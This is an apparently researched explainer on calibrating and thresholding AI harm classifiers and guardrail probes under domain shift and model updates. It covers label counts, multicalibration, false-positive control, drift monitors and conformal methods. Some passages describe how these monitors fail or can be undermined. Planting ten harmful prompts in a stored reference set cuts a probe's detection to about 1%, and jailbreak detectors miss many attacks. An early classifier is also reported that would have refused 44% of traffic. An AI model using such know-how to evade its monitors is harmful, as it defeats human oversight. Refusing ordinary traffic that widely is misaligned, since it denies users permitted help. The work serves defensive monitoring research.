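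Both models that wrote the answers had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and all tasks were in English. The judges wrote their scores as text, and one failed to produce a readable number 21% of the time. Each failure counted as a score of 0.5. For summarization and one factuality task, automatic rules and a small language model labeled the answers as correct or incorrect. The audit measured correctness, not harm, so its figure of 16 labels may not carry over to harm scores.

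### How many labels are enough?

Sixteen labels can be enough to choose *T* because it is a single number. A full calibration curve takes many more. To estimate the share of harmful texts in one bin to within 10 percentage points, a developer needs up to about 96 labels from that bin, so ten bins can take nearly 1,000. Vidgen and colleagues labelled roughly that many tweets to measure Perspective's curve.

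Developers need even more labels when harm is rare. If 5% of texts are harmful, 16 random texts have a 44% chance of containing no harmful ones, and a developer would have to label about 320 to expect 16 harmful ones. Sampling evenly across the range of scores, as Vidgen and colleagues did, requires fewer labels, but such a sample overstates how common harm is.

Proving that an old map fails takes more labels than fitting a new one. In the audit, the accuracy gap, which is the difference between the shares of correct answers in two tasks, was a weak predictor of which transfers would fail. Its correlation with the change that Platt scaling made to the Brier score was only 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero, and 0.09 for the second model's answers. The raw scores' error on the 16 target labels was a more reliable predictor. Afrin and Shihab also turned the gap into a test that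 rejects a map only when its calibration error must exceed 0.1. Even with 1,024 labels in each domain, this test detected only 13% of the failures, so a team with few labels is better off using them to fit a new map.

#### Substitutes for labels

Some methods replace labels with evidence that is easier to collect. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) had reasoning models answer each question twice and recorded whether the two answers agreed. They then used isotonic regression to map the probability the model assigned to its own words to the chance of agreement. Across nine models and five tasks, this lowered the average expected calibration error from 0.197 to 0.069. A related method that used correctness labels reached 0.051.

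This worked when the calibration questions came from the same source as the test questions. When Zollo and colleagues applied the map from one mathematics benchmark to another, the ECE was 0.140, worse than the raw probabilities' 0.101. Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that a model makes every time. A toxicity classifier gives a text the same score on every run, so agreement between runs would provide no evidence.

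Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, trained a second model to predict a language model's calibration curve on a new topic from a few unlabelled examples. This lowered the calibration error of Google's PaLM2-Large on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, by 16% compared with temperature scaling. Like any method that uses no labels from the new topic, it can't guarantee calibration there.

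A team may also have confirmed harmful texts but no confirmed harmless ones. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows how to estimate calibration from these and unlabelled texts, if the base rate is known. Suppose 5% of all texts are harmful, and 30% of harmful texts and 3% of all texts score between 0.7 and 0.8. Then 0.05 × 0.30 ÷ 0.03 = 50% of the texts in that range are harmful. The confirmed texts must be a random sample of the harmful texts in the target domain. User reports usually wouldn't be, since people tend to report obvious cases.

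### Calibrating many groups at once

A developer may not know which domain comes next. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a fairness condition, aims to make scores robust in advance. For every score *s* and every group *g* in a chosen collection, it requires:

P(harmful | score = *s*, text in group *g*) = *s*

Groups can overlap, so one text can count as banter, as Spanish and as a comment about football.

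Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, describe a standard procedure:

1. For every combination of group and score, multiply its share of all texts by the squared gap between the score and the actual share of harmful texts.
2. Take the combination with the largest result and replace its score with the actual share.
3. Repeat until all groups are within a chosen tolerance.

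In the source domain of the banter example, banter with a score of 0.6 made up 10% of all texts and was harmful 20% of the time, which gives 0.10 × 0.4² = 0.016. Insults with the same score made up 20% of all texts and were harmful 80% of the time, which gives 0.20 × 0.2² = 0.008. Because banter's value is larger, the procedure changes banter's score to 0.2 first, then the insults' score to 0.8. Each step lowers the Brier score by exactly the amount calculated for it, so the procedure eventually stops.

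#### Why calibration survives a change in the mix

Futami and Ishida write multicalibration as a condition on averages. For every group and every range of scores, the average over all source texts of

(1 if the text is in the group and the score range, otherwise 0) × (label − score)

must be close to zero.

Banter is 2.4 times as common in the target as in the source, insults are 0.3 times as common, and neutral texts are equally common. The target's average error in any score range is therefore 2.4 times the source's average for banter, plus 0.3 times its average for insults, plus its average for neutral texts. If all three averages are zero, the target's average error is also zero, whatever the multipliers are, so the developer doesn't need to know the new mix or estimate any weights.

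Scores are only approximately calibrated on real groups, and the multipliers enlarge the remaining error. If each average is within 0.005 of zero, the target's average is within 3.7 × 0.005 = 0.019. But a group that makes up 1% of the source can meet this tolerance even if the average error on its texts is 0.5. If this group made up half the target, its multiplier would be 50, and the scores could be badly wrong.

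According to Futami and Ishida, the number of labels needed to estimate the worst of these averages grows only with the logarithm of the number of combinations of group and score range. With ten score ranges, going from 20 groups to 2,000 takes about 1.8 times as many labels. But rare groups still need enough labels of their own.

#### What the theory promises

In 2022, Kim, Kern and colleagues applied this reasoning to surveys and similar studies, in work on what they called universal adaptability. According to *HappyMap* (2023), they showed that a multicalibrated predictor estimates an average in an unseen target about as accurately as the best importance weights in a chosen class, so the estimate is good if the true weights belong to that class. In the banter example, the original scores give an estimate of 18% harmful texts in the target, while scores of 0.2 and 0.8 give the true share,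 9.6%. For such averages, it is enough that the mean score in each group equals the group's share of harmful texts, a weaker condition than full multicalibration. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) reports that in later studies, multicalibrated predictors performed as well as importance weighting, and often better.

*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) uses whole domains as the groups. If 85% of patients with a score of 0.9 are ill in one hospital and 95% are in another, the classifier may be relying on something that differs between hospitals, such as the marks technicians put on X-rays. A classifier calibrated in both hospitals is also calibrated for any mixture of their patients.

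Wald and colleagues prove a stronger result for linear classifiers with normally distributed features. If the classifier is calibrated on more than twice as many domains as it has unreliable features, and these domains are varied enough, it must ignore those features. It is then calibrated on new domains too, including ones that aren't mixtures of the old ones. Real text classifiers aren't linear. Wald and colleagues use the theorem to motivate their experiments.

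One of those experiments used CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity and grouped by the demographics they mention. Ordinary isotonic regression on the pooled comments raised a standard classifier's accuracy across groups from 63.7% to 77.0%. Choosing the isotonic map that minimised the error in the worst group raised it to 79.0%, and penalising calibration errors in every group during further training raised it to 80.4%, so a single pooled map accounted for most of the gain. The test comments mentioned the same demographic groups as the training comments. The penalty also raised accuracy from 66.7% to 75.8% on images of tissue from a hospital absent from the training data.

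#### Newer tests on text

Fedorova and colleagues tested multicalibration on BeaverTails, a dataset of chatbot replies that people labelled safe or unsafe. Grouping the requests by topic and calibrating on all topics at once lowered the Brier score of Qwen3-8B's safety judgments from 0.166 to 0.107. They then added groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it described a concrete way the reply could cause harm. This lowered the Brier score further, to 0.102, but raised the calibration error in the worst topic.

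Those results are for new examples from the same dataset. To test transfer, Fedorova and colleagues took scores for whether Qwen3-8B's answers were correct, calibrated them on one question-answering benchmark, and applied them to another. The table gives the Brier scores for some of the twelve transfers, with a same-benchmark result in the last row.

| Calibrated on | Tested on | Raw scores | One map for all | Topic groups | Reasoning groups |
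|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.187 | 0.171 | 0.147 |
| TriviaQA | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.159 |
| MMLU | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.464 | 0.468 | 0.245 |
| PopQA | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.439 | 0.432 | 0.240 |
| PopQA | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.125 |

Topic groups worked well between MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, but in three of the twelve transfers they were worse than the raw scores. The largest failures were between MMLU and PopQA. The model answered 83% of MMLU questions correctly and 21% of PopQA questions. PopQA asks about obscure facts, so the model's accuracy on what looks like the same topic can be very different in the two datasets.

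Groups based on reasoning transferred better in every case, probably because a model expresses doubt or corrects itself in similar ways on both benchmarks. But from MMLU to PopQA, their Brier score was still 0.245 (lower is better). A developer who knew only PopQA's base rate could have predicted 21% for every question and scored 0.166.

Evidence from non-text data is mixed. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a multicalibration method that Meta uses on hundreds of models. In live tests, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. But *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) cites a 2024 study that found multicalibration had little effect on tabular data. Multicalibration has little to correct when a classifier is already well calibrated in most groups.

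#### Texts that the source doesn't contain

Multicalibration also assumes that people would label each text the same way in the new domain. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the theory to cases where the labels change too, but the groups must then capture how the frequency of every combination of text and label changes. A developer would therefore have to anticipate how a new policy or panel of annotators would change the labels.

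Multicalibration does not cover a kind of text that is missing from the source data, whichever groups are chosen. If chatbot replies make up none of the labelled data but a fifth of the target, reweighting the labelled data cannot reproduce the target, because any multiple of zero is zero. A scorer multicalibrated on newspaper comments will still assign each reply to the groups of comments it resembles and return a score that looks as trustworthy as any other.

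A developer can at least check for a mismatch between domains by training a classifier to distinguish source texts from target texts. If the classifier is almost always right, as it was for the eight tasks in the judge audit, the labelled source texts may have little in common with the target texts. The developer then needs labels from the target domain, starting with the kinds of text missing from the source sample.

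## How can a deployed classifier keep its rate of false alarms steady?

An operator who can't get accurate probabilities in a new domain may still be able to keep the false-positive rate (FPR) steady. At a given threshold, the FPR depends only on how harmless texts score, so the operator can reset the threshold using a sample of recent harmless texts. Accurate probabilities also require an estimate of how common harm is and examples of harmful texts, which are hard to collect in advance for new kinds of attack.

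Resetting thresholds on real users' prompts mostly worked for the jailbreak detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested. With thresholds set to allow 5% false positives, MTK's false positive rate on ToxicChat was 3.2% to 5.4% across the four chatbots, but at those thresholds it caught only 55% to 74% of attacks on average.

### When the "harmless" texts include harmful ones

Live traffic is the obvious source of recent texts, but some of it is harmful. Suppose an operator who accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless messages collects 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. At the correct threshold, the classifier flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless messages and perhaps 80 of the harmful ones. An operator who assumes that every message is harmless will allow only 100 flags instead of 179. This sets the threshold too high, so the classifier misses more harmful messages than necessary.

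The error grows during an attack. If 500 of the 10,000 messages are harmful, the new threshold still lets the system flag only 100 messages, so it misses at least 80% of the harmful ones.

A few planted texts can do similar damage. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) replaced ten of 1,000 stored prompts with the harmful prompts that a probe scored highest, then reset the probe's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on that set. That rate allows ten flags among 1,000 prompts, and the planted prompts used up all ten. The probe then caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

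Using the classifier's own scores to clean the sample causes the opposite error. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) built a collection of harmless prompts and dropped those that the classifier scored above 0.5, which removed 62% of the creative-writing prompts. Leong used the collection to test a monitor, but a threshold set on it could not exceed 0.5 and would flag every harmless story that scores higher.

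A reviewer can check the sample without reading all of it, because only the highest-scoring texts determine the threshold. In the first example, the reviewer could start with the highest-scoring message and work down until finding about 100 harmless ones, which would take about 180 labels. Harmful messages further down would remain in the sample but barely affect the result.

### How many harmless texts are enough?

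The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the error at every possible threshold at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the FPR measured on *m* random harmless texts differs from the true FPR by at most

√(log(2/δ) ÷ 2*m*)

With 200 texts and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the possible error is 0.096, or about 10 percentage points. A threshold that flags 5% of those texts could therefore have a true FPR of almost 15%. Reducing the possible error to 1 point takes about 18,400 texts.

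An operator who needs only one threshold can use exact binomial bounds, which are tighter. If 10 of 200 harmless texts exceed the threshold, the 95% interval for the true false positive rate is 2.4% to 9.0%. Estimating a 5% false positive rate to within 1 percentage point takes about 1,900 harmless texts instead of 18,400.

Repeated trials show a similar spread. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) reports setting a watermark detector's threshold for a 5% false positive rate (FPR) on each of 20 random samples of 200. On the remaining data, the FPR averaged 4.8% but ranged from 2.4% to 8.6%.

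For small budgets, the relative error matters more, since an error of 1 point would double a 1% FPR. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a planning rule for the number of harmless texts:

*n* ≈ 4 ÷ (*r*² × *p*)

Here *p* is the target FPR and *r* is the acceptable relative error, at roughly 95% confidence.

| Target FPR | Within 50% of target | Within 25% | Within 10% |
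|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 160 | 640 | 4,000 |
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4,000,000 |

Multiplying *n* by *p* gives the number of harmless texts above the threshold, which is 16, 64 or 400 for the three columns, whatever the target. A busy service can score 64,000 messages quickly, and a reviewer who works down from the highest scores needs to find only about 64 harmless ones. The service therefore needs far fewer labels than the table suggests, unless harmful messages greatly outnumber false alarms among the highest scores.

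### Keeping a score's meaning through model updates

Scores can change even if the traffic doesn't. Perspective's silent updates changed the scores its users received, and an activation probe's scores can change when a developer replaces the language model whose activations it uses. Shire and Kim set probes' thresholds for a 1% FPR, then replaced the language model with a later version without changing the probe or the threshold. Across the 18 combinations of model update and dataset in their main results, the FPR at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

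After Mistral-7B-Instruct was updated from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe's detection rate fell from 74% to 37%. This was the one large fall in detection, and it could easily go unnoticed because the probe also raised about 95% fewer false alarms.

Operators can store a set of harmless prompts and, when the model is updated, score them again with the new model and reset the threshold. Shire and Kim report this repair in nine comparisons, mostly updates from a base model to its chat version, and the average false positive rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The repair requires that the stored prompts still resemble current traffic and that nobody has tampered with them.

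#### A fixed scale of false-positive rates

If many customers use the same classifier, each of them would have to reset their own thresholds after every update. Berlin proposes that the developer remap the scores instead, so that a given value always corresponds to the same FPR. For each new version, the developer would:

1. Score a large sample of harmless cases.
2. Estimate the FPR at each raw score from the share of cases that score at least as high.
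3. Convert that FPR to a fixed scale, on which 0.3 always means 1% and 0.5 always means 0.1%.

Berlin tested this on a credit-card fraud detector, fitting the map on 59,706 legitimate transactions and checking it on 139,315 others.

| Remapped score | Target FPR | Raw score in this test | FPR on the other transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 0.0008 | 10.053% |
| 0.30 | 1% | 0.0036 | 1.023% |
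| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.0207 | 0.1005% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% | 0.9993 | 0.0093% |

The relative error was at most 2.3% for targets from 10% to 0.1%, and 7.2% at 0.01%. Some of this accuracy was luck. Only about 60 of the transactions used for fitting scored above the 0.1% threshold, so by Berlin's planning rule an error of 26% would have been unsurprising. At 0.01%, the detector flagged 13 of the transactions not used for fitting, and the exact 95% interval for the FPR is 0.005% to 0.016%. Berlin tested only one version of one detector, on a single split of the data. The method uses only the ranking of harmless scores, so it should also work for text classifiers and successive updates, but Berlin tested neither.

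A customer of such a classifier could block messages at 0.5, send those above 0.3 to a reviewer, and keep both rules after an update. The customer could also plan for about 1,000 false alarms per million harmless messages at 0.5. But the developer has to refit the map if harmless traffic changes, even when the model stays the same.

The remapped score isn't a probability of harm. In Berlin's data, where 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent, the detector caught 83% of the fraud at a remapped score of 0.5, so about 59% of its flags were correct. If fraud were ten times rarer, only about 12% would be correct at the same score.

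The score also doesn't guarantee a detection rate. A new version could miss twice as much fraud and still have the same FPR at a threshold of 0.5. Berlin recommends comparing versions' detection rates at a fixed FPR before release, which does require examples of fraud.

### Detecting a shift from the scores alone

Operators usually know when they update a model, but users can change what they write at any time. Leong tested a monitor that uses only scores, comparing those of the latest 100 or 200 messages with those of an equally large harmless reference sample. It measures the difference with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap, at any score, between the shares of the two groups that fall below that score. If 80% of the reference texts but only 50% of the latest messages score below 0.1, the statistic is at least 0.3. Leong used 50 streams of harmless prompts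 to set the alarm level so that about 3% of these streams would trigger it.

Leong ran 800 tests with four classifiers and five kinds of shift. Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from another source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. In 86.8% of tests, the monitor detected the shift and raised no alarm on a matching stream without one. With a window of 100 messages, detection took about 40 messages on average. Every shifted stream eventually triggered an alarm, so the other 13.2% of tests failed because of false alarms, either before the shift or on the matching stream.

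These shifts were unusually easy to detect, because the traffic changed abruptly from harmless to mostly harmful. In a simulation where only some of the messages changed, at least 20% of them had to change for the KS test to detect the shift 80% of the time, and detection took about 365 messages. The delay also depended on the classifier. Paraphrased harmful prompts triggered the alarm after an average of 28 messages for a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier and 86 for Google's ShieldGemma.

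Ordinary variety in harmless traffic caused many false alarms. When Leong mixed general prompts with code, creative writing and long conversations, the share of harmless streams that triggered the DeBERTa monitor rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm level on the mixture lowered that share to 2.6%. Like the classifier's threshold, the monitor's alarm level needs to be set on harmless texts that resemble real traffic.

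Even a low false alarm rate per stream adds up. In the main experiment, the best classifier's monitor raised an alarm on 2% of harmless streams of 500 prompts. At that rate, a service that receives a million harmless messages a day, or 2,000 such streams, would get about 40 false alarms a day.

An alarm from the monitor shows that the scores have changed, but not whether the classifier's errors have. Shire and Kim applied a KS test to the scores of stored harmless prompts before and after model updates. When the false positive rate had neither doubled nor halved, the test correctly raised no alarm in only 54% of cases. Errors can also change without an alarm, because the mix of banter and insults can change without affecting the distribution of scores. The monitor is therefore most useful for deciding when to label a new sample.

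### Where the conformal guarantee ends

Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, without assuming that the scores are calibrated. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, use one to decide how much of a language model's reasoning to keep before the first error. Their rule accepts a threshold if

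(1 + number of errors among *n* examples) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ α

For a harm classifier, the examples can be harmless texts and the errors can be false alarms. With 200 texts and a budget α of 5%, the rule allows up to nine false alarms, since (9 + 1)/(200 + 1) is just below 5%. The next harmless text then has at most a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm.

That guarantee is an average over all the samples the operator might have drawn. If the operator allows nine false alarms, about 45% of possible samples give a threshold whose true FPR is above 5%. To be 95% confident that the threshold's true FPR is at most 5%, the operator can allow only four false alarms among the 200 texts.

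Both guarantees require exchangeability, which means that the old texts and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Random draws from the same traffic meet this condition, but new topics or users can break it. Weighted conformal prediction is meant to correct for such changes with importance weights. Its guarantee holds if the operator knows the true weights, but in practice the operator has to estimate them with a classifier that distinguishes old texts from new ones.

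Leong tested weighting after a shift, using a system that returned "harmful", "harmless" or, when unsure, both. The returned set was meant to contain the correct label for 90% of texts. For three of the four classifiers, the estimated weights were all equal, because the old and new texts could be told apart perfectly and every weight hit its lower limit. On paraphrased harmful prompts, Llama Guard 3's sets contained the correct label about 18% of the time without weighting and 19% with it. DeBERTa improved from about 40% to 79%, still below the target.

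Compressing the classifiers' internal representations to 32 numbers made the old and new texts harder to tell apart, so the weights became useful again. This raised Llama Guard 3's figure from 55.5% to 88.5% on a collection of known jailbreaks. Leong measured the improvement only for that kind of shift. The weighting also assumes that the mix of texts changes while each text keeps its label, but Leong's old examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so no theorem covers the results.

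Weighting may be unnecessary when a shift is mild. *VX-One* (2026) describes a classifier for network-security alerts whose unweighted prediction sets contained the correct label 89.5% to 93.5% of the time in each of twelve test weeks. Weighting changed this rate by at most 2.2 percentage points, in no consistent direction. The paper calls weighting with estimated weights "mitigation, not guarantee".

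### What providers say about their thresholds

OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced scores that more accurately represented the probability of a policy violation and would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". In its current guide, however, OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so custom policies that rely on the scores "may need recalibration over time". It also advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy instead of blocking content automatically.

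OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) doesn't give a false positive rate at any threshold, so developers can't use it to choose a suitable one. It reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. This area measures how well the scores rank content, and it depends on how common each category is in the test set. The service is free, so a developer can regularly rescore a stored set of harmless texts and check whether the share above each threshold has changed.

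Anthropic's constitutional classifiers guard its Claude chatbots and are trained on synthetic examples based on a written list of allowed and forbidden content. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early prototype would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. For a later version focused on chemical weapons, Anthropic chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within several limits on false alarms. Under one limit, refusals of multi-turn WildChat conversations could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points.

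On 5,000 real Claude.ai conversations, that version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, within the 0.5-point limit. That increase amounts to only 19 conversations, so by Berlin's planning rule the true increase could easily be almost 50% larger.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four later systems for guarding against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set the first two systems' thresholds for a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, and the rates in production were 0.073% and 0.038%. These thresholds led to fewer flags than planned, unlike the thresholds from curated prompts. Fewer flags are convenient for users, but the second system could have used a lower threshold and perhaps caught more attacks while staying within the 0.1% target. The other two systems, which use a lightweight first check to decide what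 a more compute-intensive classifier examines, had refusal rates of 0.036% and 0.050%.

The 0.050% refusal rate comes from a month in which the newest system scored real traffic without blocking anything. A trial like this lets an operator measure the refusal rate without labels and before any user sees a wrong refusal. The refusal rate includes correct refusals, so when harmful requests are very rare, it is effectively an upper limit on the false positive rate.
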